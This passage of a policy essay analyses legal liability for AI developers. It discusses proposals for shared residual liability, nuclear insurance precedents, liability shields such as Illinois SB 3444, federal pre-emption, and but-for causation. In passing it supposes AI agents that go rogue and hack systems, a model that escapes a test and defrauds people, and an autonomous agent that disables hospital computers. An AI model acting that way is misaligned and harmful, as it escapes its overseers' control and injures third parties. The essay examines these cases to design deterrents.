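### Bills that would impose liability

Weil thinks legislatures should act early, because developers respond to the liability they expect and courts may take years to settle what developers are liable for. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) calls for changes that would make companies liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

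That month Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), it could expose both the developers of AI agents and the firms that use them to lawsuits and prosecution if an agent hacked something. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The bill had not passed by 9 November. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for harm by agents, especially for model developers.

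The bill covers both developers and their business customers, so its effect on developers would depend partly on how the two divide the cost of liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These terms do not bind a third party who sues the provider, but they could leave customers to bear losses that the provider was better placed to prevent.

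Bills in Rhode Island and New York come closer to Weil's proposal, and he supports the principle behind them, which is that somebody should have to pay if an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. Under the bills, the developer would pay, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended the harm or was negligent. A victim suing OpenAI would not have to show what the company should have done differently.

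A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, would apply strict liability only to frontier developers and only after a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. A large developer could probably pay for a disaster near these thresholds, so the bill would give it a reason to prevent one, but the developer would still be unable to pay for a much larger disaster. The bill also would not cover the kind of accident that Weil wants to make expensive, such as the drug trial with 100 injured people and $10 million of harm.

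## The case for making rivals pay for one another's catastrophes

Strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance all lose their force once the damage exceeds what a developer and its insurer can pay. Friedman (2025), then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the developer's competitors should pay the rest. He thinks this would also counteract the race, because each developer would have a financial stake in how careful the others were. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A few technology companies might be able to pay for damage on Katrina's scale, but no company could pay for a pandemic.

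### Dividing a trillion-dollar bill

Suppose that developer A has $200 billion of assets and one of its models causes $1 trillion of damage. A court finds A liable under the existing rules on fault and causation, which Friedman's scheme leaves unchanged. A pays out all its assets, and developers B, C and D owe the remaining $800 billion, although none of them did anything wrong. They divide it according to how risky each of them is. The table shows what they would owe if their risk weights were 50, 30 and 20 per cent. It also shows what would happen if D were a foreign firm outside the scheme, and if the damage were as large as the pandemic's.

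| | Risk weight | $1 trillion of damage | $1 trillion, with D outside | $16 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | – | $200bn | $200bn | $200bn |
| B owes | 50% | $400bn | $500bn | $7,900bn |
| C owes | 30% | $240bn | $300bn | $4,740bn |
| D owes | 20% | $160bn | $0 | $3,160bn |

A formula would weight each developer's share of the damages by factors such as its computing power, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in its models, and its revenue from AI. Friedman bases this on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks by formula. A developer that reduced its own risk would owe less when another developer's model caused a disaster.

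Joint and several liability, by contrast, falls only on firms that share responsibility for the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), for instance, would authorise it "across the AI value chain", which covers a developer's business partners rather than its rivals. Friedman's scheme, in which A's product is known to have done the damage, also differs from market-share and risk-contribution liability, which divide the blame when nobody can tell whose product was responsible.

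In the example, A's rivals pay nothing until A has run out of money. Friedman calls this an exhaustion threshold and has doubts about it. A might be close to a breakthrough in safety, and if it collapsed, a less scrupulous firm or a foreign competitor might pick up its staff and technology. He says the rivals could instead start paying once damages passed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what A could afford, or when a public authority decided that they should. Lawmakers could also keep the exhaustion threshold but make exceptions for firms worth saving.

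The scheme gives the rivals a reason to watch A before anything goes wrong. If A has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, B expects to pay $400 million a year for it, C $240 million and D $160 million. Under ordinary liability they would expect to pay nothing. If inspections costing $300 million a year could halve the chance, they would save B $200 million, C $120 million and D $80 million. No rival would pay for the inspections on its own, but if they split the bill, they would come out $100 million ahead in total.

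Developers who must pay for one another's catastrophes need a way to share the cost of watching one another. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests agreements on safety practices and outside audits, or a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. He points out that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete and could buy commercial insurance. He also expects developers to give away tools for controlling AI systems, because each would save money whenever a rival used one to avoid a catastrophe. This would partly solve the problem that nobody will pay to develop safeguards that rivals can copy, but only for disasters too big for the responsible firm to pay for.

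### Insurers and nuclear reactors

Friedman bases the proposal on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its policyholders' claims. This shows that a state can make competitors cover one another's debts, but it is weak evidence that they will police one another, because regulators already do much of the policing. They set solvency requirements and can take control of an insurer that runs short of capital. They can also spot financial trouble early in an insurer's accounts, whereas a developer's accounts would not reveal that its model was dangerous.

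Nuclear power is a closer precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large American reactor must have two layers of cover for harm to the public. The first is commercial insurance, which was $300 million in 2003 (Federal Register, 2003). If an accident costs more than that, reactor owners across the country pay "deferred premiums" into a pool, which is the second layer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the current maximum at $158.026 million per reactor for each accident. The owner can owe no more than $24.714 million of that a year, so the full sum would take seven annual payments. Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023) includes a 5 per cent surcharge for administrative costs, for a total of about $165.9 million.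 The Commission must adjust the amounts for inflation at least every five years. In 2003 the maximum was $83.9 million.

A hundred reactors would raise at most $16.6 billion, far less than in the example, where B alone would owe about 2,400 times as much as the owner of one reactor. The nuclear pool also starts paying when the insurance runs out, even if the responsible company still has plenty of money. The maximum is a flat amount per reactor, so an owner can't reduce it by running a safer plant.

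### What made nuclear operators inspect one another

Congress added the pool in 1975. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes the pool as "quite like shared residual liability" and finds that it did not lead the operators to form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves. They did both only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which turned the public and regulators against the whole industry and made operators realise that one careless company could ruin them all.

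The body they set up, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants, issues report cards and shares good practice. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only members of the institute and considers its inspections when setting premiums. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can be ruthless. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recounts how it once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout regards the industry as an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

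In the best precedent for making rivals share the bill, then, it seems that the shared bill did not by itself make them inspect one another. Trout thinks part of the reason was that operators would pay into the pool only after an accident, whereas they paid the mutual's premiums in advance. But the mutual, the public backlash and the threat of tougher regulation all arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The years from 1975 to 1979 were also a weak test of the pool, because no major accident had yet shown operators how much they could owe for one another's failures. A bill of $400 billion might have prompted them to act sooner.

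Trout favours compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, so his employer could benefit from his argument. Yet some of his evidence counts against commercial insurance. The investor-owned American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and paying premiums had not prevented it. Trout concludes that mutual insurers do better, because their customers own them and gain directly from fewer accidents.

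He would therefore require a few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of roughly 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, but he expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. Developers would then have good reason to form a mutual, especially if the government threatened to make insurers jointly cover them at a higher price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, later listed a mutual for frontier developers among the possible ways to cover the largest risks, though not every contributor endorses every claim in it.

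A mutual offering $2 billion of cover would pay very little of a trillion-dollar bill. It would be useful mainly as a permanent inspector, funded in advance by developers. Friedman's scheme could add the threat of larger payments. He says the two are compatible, since insurance would only raise the level of losses at which rivals had to start paying.

### Whether firms would lean on the pool

An exhaustion threshold mostly answers the obvious objection to Friedman's scheme, which is that insurance can make people careless because somebody else pays for their accidents (moral hazard). With the threshold, A loses its entire $200 billion whether or not a pool exists, and it would never have paid the other $800 billion.

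Making rivals pay before developer A has exhausted its own assets would weaken A's incentive to prevent a disaster, which is a serious objection to lower thresholds. Suppose A could halve its one-in-a-thousand annual chance of disaster by spending $60 million a year. If rivals paid only after A's assets ran out, the precaution would save A $100 million a year in expected damages, so A would spend the money. If rivals took over once damages reached $50 billion, it would save A only $25 million a year, and A would not spend it.

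Friedman suggests that A could repay its rivals over time, or lose government grants and legal protections. Either would restore some of A's incentive. He also relies on the risk weights, but these don't help much here, because A's weight affects only what A owes for other firms' disasters. The weights are also crude, because they are based on computing power, parameters and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than its care. A company that doubled its spending on testing would not reduce its weight. Friedman warns that a safety rule based on the number of parameters could soon become outdated as smaller models become dangerous, and the same could happen to his formula.

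Trout argues that insurers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones can still charge more for larger operations, which discourages firms from doing too much of something dangerous. Risk weights based on size would have a similar effect, which might satisfy someone who wanted to slow the race.

Friedman's last reply is that when a developer is too poor to pay for its disasters, the public already bears the losses. His scheme shifts those losses to the industry, which is better placed to prevent the disasters. If B suspects that the pool has made A reckless, B has even more reason to intervene. This is a good answer if B can find out what A is doing and make A stop.

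### A pool that cannot pay

The scheme also assumes that B, C and D can pay their shares. If B could raise only $250 billion of its $400 billion, victims would be $150 billion short. The law could pass the shortfall on to C and D in proportion to their weights, which would raise their bills to $330 billion and $220 billion and might bankrupt them too. Friedman worries that A's collapse could set back safety work, and the worry applies at least as strongly to the collapse of B, C or D, which may have been careful all along.

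There may be few competitors to share the bill. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments of the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. If one of them failed, most of the burden could fall on the other two. If a flaw common to several developers' models caused the disaster, the firms that were supposed to help compensate one developer's victims would already owe compensation to their own.

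The nuclear pool avoids a chain of bankruptcies by limiting what each reactor owner pays. A limit of $50 billion on each of A's three rivals would do the same here, but victims would then receive only $350 billion of their $1 trillion, and the amount B expects to pay for A would fall from $400 million a year to $50 million. Trout (2024) suggests that liability far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. He offers this as an argument for a limit, but he gives no evidence for the figure, and in a race the law may need to encourage developers to do less.

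### Watching a competitor without joining it

To inspect A properly, B would need to see its unreleased models, test results and security arrangements, which A would least want to show a competitor. Friedman's claim that developers know more about AI than regulators do is true of their own systems, but B may know little more than a regulator about what A is building. The nuclear precedent makes his case look stronger than it is, because most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost no customers by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants.

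Outside auditors would help, and the evaluators to whom Anthropic has promised employee-like access could perhaps report to a mutual. But inspectors also need some power over the firm they inspect. A mutual could raise A's premiums or refuse to insure it, which would be serious if A could not legally operate without insurance. The nuclear institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. B has no comparable power over A if it can only complain.

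Developers that cooperate may do so against the public's interest. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout writes that other plant owners, who were then learning to police one another, pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers that shared liability would have a similar reason to keep evidence out of court, because none would owe anything for a rival's catastrophe unless the rival lost its case.

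The danger is greater under a negligence rule, because courts often judge care by industry practice. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer could therefore keep claims down by keeping standards low. Developers that paid for one another's negligence would have the same temptation. Strict liability would remove it, because they would then pay for a rival's catastrophe however low the industry's standards were. The choice of liability rule could therefore determine whether rivals demand higher or lower standards of one another, although Friedman presents his scheme's compatibility with any rule as a strength.

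Friedman thinks that courts would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety under antitrust law, and that the statute could include an exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption would address the developers' legal risk, but they could still use safety as a pretext to keep out newcomers. They would have good reason to fear newcomers, because a start-up with $1 billion of assets could cause the same trillion-dollar disaster and leave everyone else with $999 billion to pay.

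A foreign developer outside the scheme would pay for nobody's disasters. If D were such a firm, B would owe an extra $100 billion and C an extra $60 billion, as the table shows. D could also keep competing for their customers without carrying this risk, and B and C could not make it accept inspections. Friedman mentions foreign competitors as possible buyers of a failed developer's assets. That is a reason to keep that developer in business, but it would not bring the foreign firm into the pool.

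### Winning first when everyone shares the bill

Shared residual liability would charge a developer for some of the harm it does by making its rivals hurry. Suppose B released a model early, A cut its testing to catch up, and A's annual chance of disaster rose from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. B's expected liability would rise by $200 million a year, giving it a reason to slow down that neither ordinary damages nor Weil's punitive damages would provide.

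But B's success could also make A less dangerous by taking away its customers. If B reached the market first and that halved A's chance of disaster, B would save $200 million a year. Sharing the bill would then give developers more reason to win, particularly those that think they are more careful than their rivals, as most probably do. Whether the scheme calms or intensifies the race depends on which effect is larger. This can't be judged from the nuclear industry's experience, because its operators were not racing.

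A developer could also avoid paying by giving up frontier work, if the law then let it leave the pool. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, explaining that he stopped holding back on AI because "it's happening whether I do it or not". Under shared residual liability, taking part would cost more than staying out. Unfortunately, the developers most worried about a disaster would expect to pay the most. A developer in B's position that put A's annual chance of disaster at 1 per cent would expect to pay $4 billion a year, while one that put it at 0.01 per cent would expect to pay $40 million. The more worried firm might therefore quit while the more confident one kept building.

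Trout argues that falling behind is probably a more pressing threat to many start-ups' survival than a rare disaster. A rival's disaster may seem even more remote. He also doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if his company had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He offers this as a gut feeling, and $80 billion is only a fifth of what B would owe in the example.

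## The case for limiting developers' liability

Liability imposes costs on the firms that courts can reach. In the earlier example, holding only the careful firm strictly liable left it with costs of $13 million, while its careless rival had none. People who want to limit liability fear that damages would similarly slow down careful American developers and do little about anyone else. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, makes this case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that tort law should deal with many of the injuries AI will cause. He mainly objects to making developers pay for what their customers do with a model.

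### Juries, rich defendants and delay

Ball objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first real standards for frontier AI, in whatever order accidents led to lawsuits. Juries have also awarded very different damages for similar harms, and some critics of American tort law call it a lottery.

Random verdicts would ruin deterrence. Suppose a jury tossed a coin to decide whether the company in the example had been negligent. The company would expect to pay $5 million in damages with moderate precautions and $7.5 million without them, so it would not spend $3 million on precautions to save $2.5 million. But juries don't have to be very accurate to do better. If they found careless companies negligent 60 per cent of the time and careful ones 40 per cent, the precautions would save $5 million in expected damages, more than their $3 million cost.

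Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had injured somebody with Manus, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest firm to sue, however little it had contributed to the injury. Under negligence, Anthropic would owe no damages if it had been careful and the court got the facts right, but it would still have to pay its lawyers. Ball's objection is stronger when a court finds the rich firm slightly at fault and joint and several liability makes it pay the other defendants' shares of the damages. Several liability, under which each firm pays only its own share, would solve that problem without shielding developers from liability, but victims would collect less.

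Ball bases his argument about uncertainty on the race with China, in which he says "every month matters". He thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back by far more than a month. However, this reasoning counts equally against any safety measure that takes a month, including the ones he wants developers to adopt.

He also points to the 1980s, when makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, day-care providers and municipalities could not afford or obtain liability insurance. Without coverage, a large AI developer could self-insure, but a start-up might have to close. However, a start-up with few assets has less to lose in court than a large developer. Gabriel Weil's proposal to require insurance by law would hurt small firms most.

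Ball's last complaint is that tort cases waste money. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines. This is a good argument for a cheaper way of paying victims, but it has little to do with deterrence, because a developer loses the same amount whoever receives it.

### Whether AI is like electricity

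Ball thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as telephones and electricity, with so many uses that no developer could pay for all the misuses. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. Ball imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the spring's owner were liable for everything people did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

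The comparison is weaker where a developer can reduce misuse with reasonable effort. A power company can't tell whether a customer is using its electricity to design a weapon, but a developer can train a model to refuse such requests and can watch for people who make them. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for tasks such as monitoring and making models resist manipulation. He wants developers to do this work, but doubts that lawsuits are a good way to make them.

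He would also leave developers liable for harm their systems cause when no customer has misused them. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI should probably face liability if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was similar, so his shield would not have covered it.

In an essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers. A developer might offer a florist generous cover for accidents and a hospital much less. Taking part would shield developers from tort claims.

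A reader's reply beneath the essay objects that an injured bystander has not signed any contract. When a careless developer injures a stranger, somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the stranger is as much a policy choice as moving it to the developer. The developer could also have prevented the injury much more easily than the stranger could. Ball says the contracts could provide for third parties, but unless the law set a minimum, the developer and its customer would both save money by providing very little. The reader also argues that if lawsuits cost too much, lawmakers should make them cheaper, since high costs also keep victims out of court.

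### Protection in exchange for audits

Ball's main proposal would protect AI developers from some tort liability in exchange for accepting private regulation. A legislature would set up a commission to license private regulators, each of which would publish technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a regulator, which would certify it and audit it every year. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when other people misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdrew its certificate.

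Several regulators would compete for developers' business, which Ball hopes would keep costs down and encourage new methods. But developers might choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. If developers A and B used the same lax regulator and B's model caused a disaster, A would lose its protection too, so A would have a reason to care how B behaves, as it would in Friedman's pool. But the commission might hesitate to punish a regulator that had certified most of the industry, because careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones.

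Offering developers a liability shield in return for inspections works only if they fear being sued. Ball concedes in his essay that liability alone does little to make companies guard against catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If he is right, a shield against catastrophic claims would weaken deterrence only slightly, but developers would not accept much inspection in return for it. They would accept more in return for a shield against smaller and more frequent claims.

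Ball offers some weaker versions of the shield. The full shield could apply only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, developers could have no protection, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption would preserve much of the incentive to take care even if a regulator certified a careless company by mistake. The company in the example expects to pay $15 million if it skips its $3 million of precautions, so the presumption would have to defeat more than four-fifths of valid claims before skipping them saved the company money.

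Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot in which private "Independent Verification Organizations" would assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

### What Illinois SB 3444 offered

A bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026 offered developers protection on much easier terms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harm". It defined a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 computational operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear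 weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it until it released the model.
- It had published a report at the time of release, summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

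The developer did not have to publish anything new if it could not reasonably foresee material differences between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. This is separate from any immunity a developer might gain by working for the government. OpenAI had asked for something similar in California, where Lehane (2025) wrote to the governor about it in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

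The bill did not fit the usual arguments for limiting liability very well. It would not have helped small entrants, because a start-up whose cheaper model caused the same disaster would have had no protection. It also went well beyond misuse by customers, and could have protected a developer whose released model carried out a much larger version of the Hugging Face attack on its own.

Unlike Ball's weaker version, SB 3444 removed liability for the largest disasters and kept it for smaller ones. Suppose a model acting on its own would do $2 billion of damage, but an emergency shutdown system would limit the damage to $900 million, with no one hurt. A developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing without the shutdown system, but could owe $900 million with it.

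Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set the bar "very low" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). She noted that highly dangerous activities typically bring strict liability, but this bill would have made victims prove intention or recklessness. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

### What a published report leaves of deterrence

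Suppose the accident in the earlier example were ten times as large and the bill covered it. Precautions costing $30 million would then cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 15 to 10 per cent. Suppose also that it costs $1 million to publish the documents, or $5 million to pass an audit by an outside body that insists on the precautions. Assume that courts judge negligence correctly where the shield does not apply. The table shows the company's spending plus the damages it expects to pay.

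| Rule | Cost with precautions | Cost without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no shield | $30m | $150m |
| Shield, and the company's own protocol omits the precautions | $31m | $1m |
| Shield, and the company's own protocol promises the precautions | $31m | $151m |
| Shield, and an outside body requires the precautions | $35m | $150m |

If publication is the only condition that costs money, the shield leaves the company no financial reason to take these precautions. It pays $1 million if it is careless and $31 million if it is careful. A careful company would also be $30 million worse off than a rival that only published similar documents, the same disadvantage it would have with no liability.

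SB 3444 did require developers to follow their protocols, and the table shows that this could preserve the whole incentive if a protocol promised the right precautions. But each developer would write its own protocol, and the bill set no minimum standard for the topics it had to cover, such as testing, cybersecurity and whether outsiders would assess the model. For a model that crossed a danger threshold, the developer needed only "an illustrative summary of the potential actions" it might take. A developer that promised more would get no extra protection, and would risk losing the protection it had if it broke the promise. Developers could also redact trade secrets and security details, which might make broken promises harder to spot. The requirement to follow the protocol covered only the period before release, so it gave developers no reason to keep monitoring a model afterwards.

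The exception for recklessness would still have given developers some reason to act on dangers they knew about. It might also have discouraged them from testing thoroughly for dangers, since recklessness is easier to prove against a developer whose own tests revealed the danger. Developers would have remained liable for smaller accidents, but that liability would not have encouraged precautions that help only against catastrophes.

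Publishing developers' plans is useful because customers and officials can compare them, but a state can require publication without giving up liability. If a state does offer a liability shield in return, someone other than the developer needs to set the standard and check that the developer meets it, and Ball's proposal is at least an attempt to arrange this.

### Illinois chooses audits instead

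In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444. According to Quartz (2026), she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. According to Transformer, she said the company had been "silent" on that provision and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. Her account is hard to accept, because the shield was what the bill offered developers in return for publishing their plans, and Munis found no other means of enforcement in it. The bill's sponsor had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". On 22 May, the bill's latest deadline, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, as Illinois General Assembly's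 *SB3444* (2026) records.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo annual independent audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer can still make an audit easier to pass by promising less.

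The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims therefore cannot sue a developer just for breaking the law. They could still sue for negligence, and a failed audit might be useful evidence.

### Whether Congress will override state law

American tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could limit developers' liability nationwide by pre-empting (overriding) it with federal law. Ball would prefer Congress to enact his scheme for this reason. But the main federal efforts so far have targeted state AI regulation, and a ban on new state safety rules would not necessarily prevent negligence suits.

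In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law.

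The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

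The FRONTIER Act would keep generally applicable state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. That should include ordinary negligence. A state law imposing strict liability specifically on AI developers is a harder case, because it would not be generally applicable but would not obviously fall within the three areas either. The Act could still weaken negligence claims indirectly, by leaving victims fewer violations of state rules to cite as evidence. If Illinois's SB 3444 had passed, the Act might also have ended the bill's liability shield, which would have lapsed once federal law imposed overlapping requirements on developers.

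Obernolte hopes to pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In November Trahan proposed rewriting the clause so that stricter state laws would survive. With that change proposed and Treasury Secretary Bessent refusing to shield developers, a broad federal limit on their liability looks unlikely for now.

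## Whether "a rival would have done it anyway" is a defence in court

Whether a developer can avoid damages by arguing that its rivals would have caused harm anyway depends on what those rivals would have done. Their models might have injured different people, or given the same attacker the same help. The rivals might also have rushed out a dangerous model because the developer had released its own.

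American courts would start from the same rules in each case. Many of these rules appear in the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to. Section 26 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* contains the but-for test, under which courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

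### When the rival would have hurt somebody else

Suppose developer A carelessly releases an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers. A argues that if it had held back, its rival B would have released an equally dangerous agent, which would have shut down another hospital's computers. Even if true, this is no defence. The harm that matters is what Robertson (2009) calls "the injury in suit", the injury the plaintiff is suing over. This hospital's computers would have kept working if A had been careful, so A's carelessness caused the loss. The court has no reason to work out how many hospitals would have suffered in total.

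The same rule means that A does not have to compensate B's victims. The online textbook Open Casebook gives the example of a passenger whose driver injures her at a stop sign and has no money. She can't recover damages from another driver who had nothing to do with her injuries.

Showing that other people contributed to the hospital's loss would not help A either. Under the draft commentary on section 26, careless conduct need only be one of the causes, and the others may be innocent or wrongful, known or unknown.

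A might argue instead that it wasn't careless, because every developer releases agents this way. The court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues cite. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Causation becomes harder when a second danger threatened the same victim. Suppose two people carelessly start fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have destroyed it alone, so each person can say that the house would have burned without him, and under a simple but-for test neither would be liable. Under Section 27 of the Restatement, however, each act counts as a cause if it would have caused the harm by itself at the same time. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) traces the rule to *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota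 case in which a railway's fire had merged with another. According to Sebok's *Damages*, a later Restatement makes both wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages.

If the second fire arrives an hour after the house has burned down, courts generally treat the first fire as the cause of the loss and the second as pre-empted, meaning it would have done the damage but came too late. Whoever started the first fire can't escape liability by pointing to the second.

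The second danger can still reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a high bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an electricity company's wire to save himself, and died from the shock. The state's highest court let his family's claim go to a jury, but said the damages depended on what the fall would have done to him. If the fall would have killed him, the company would owe nothing for the loss of his life, though it might owe something for any suffering the shock caused. If it would have crippled him, the company would owe only the value of the life he would have had with those injuries.

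### When the attacker could have used another model

In the earlier example, a criminal writes a computer worm with A's unguarded model when B's, just as capable and just as unguarded, is also on sale. A's lawyers argue that if A had added safeguards, the criminal would have used B's model instead. The victims know whose model the criminal used, so they don't need the special rules for cases where the responsible maker is unknown. But they normally have to prove that the harm would not have happened without A's carelessness.

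The table shows why it matters whether this argument works as a defence. We assume that criminals who try A's model first would do $5 million of expected harm, as would those who try B's first, and that safeguards cost each firm $3 million. We also assume that safeguards always work, but that a criminal turned away by one firm then tries the other. Each figure is A's spending on safeguards plus its expected damages, under a negligence rule that treats the safeguards as reasonable care.

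| | Substitute model is a defence | Substitute model is no defence |
|---|---|---|
| B has safeguards, A has them too | $3m | $3m |
| B has safeguards, A does not | $10m | $10m |
| B has none, A has them | $3m | $3m |
| B has none, A has none either | $0 | $5m |

Safeguards would cost A and B $3 million each and prevent $10 million of harm if both added them, but none if only one did. If courts accept the defence, A saves $7 million by adding safeguards when B has them, but wastes $3 million when B doesn't. If courts reject it, adding safeguards is cheaper for A whatever B does. Society also gains when both add them, because $6 million of safeguards prevents $10 million of harm.

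The victims could first dispute the facts by arguing that B's model might have refused or written a worm that didn't work, or that the criminal might have given up. Under the usual standard of proof, they must persuade the jury that they would more likely than not have escaped the loss if A had been careful. A would therefore pay for the whole loss if there was a 40 per cent chance that B's model would have caused it anyway, but nothing if the chance was 60 per cent. A small improvement in B's model could remove A's liability completely. The victims would also need evidence about that model, most of which B would hold.

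Victims could also insist that the court consider each of them separately. Suppose a worm hits one vulnerable computer in ten, at random. Even if the criminal would certainly have used B's model to write another worm, that worm would have had only a 10 per cent chance of hitting any particular victim. Each victim could then show that they would probably have escaped harm without A's carelessness, although the total damage would have been the same. This argument fails if both worms would exploit the same weakness and hit the same computers, or if the criminal was determined to attack one particular hospital.

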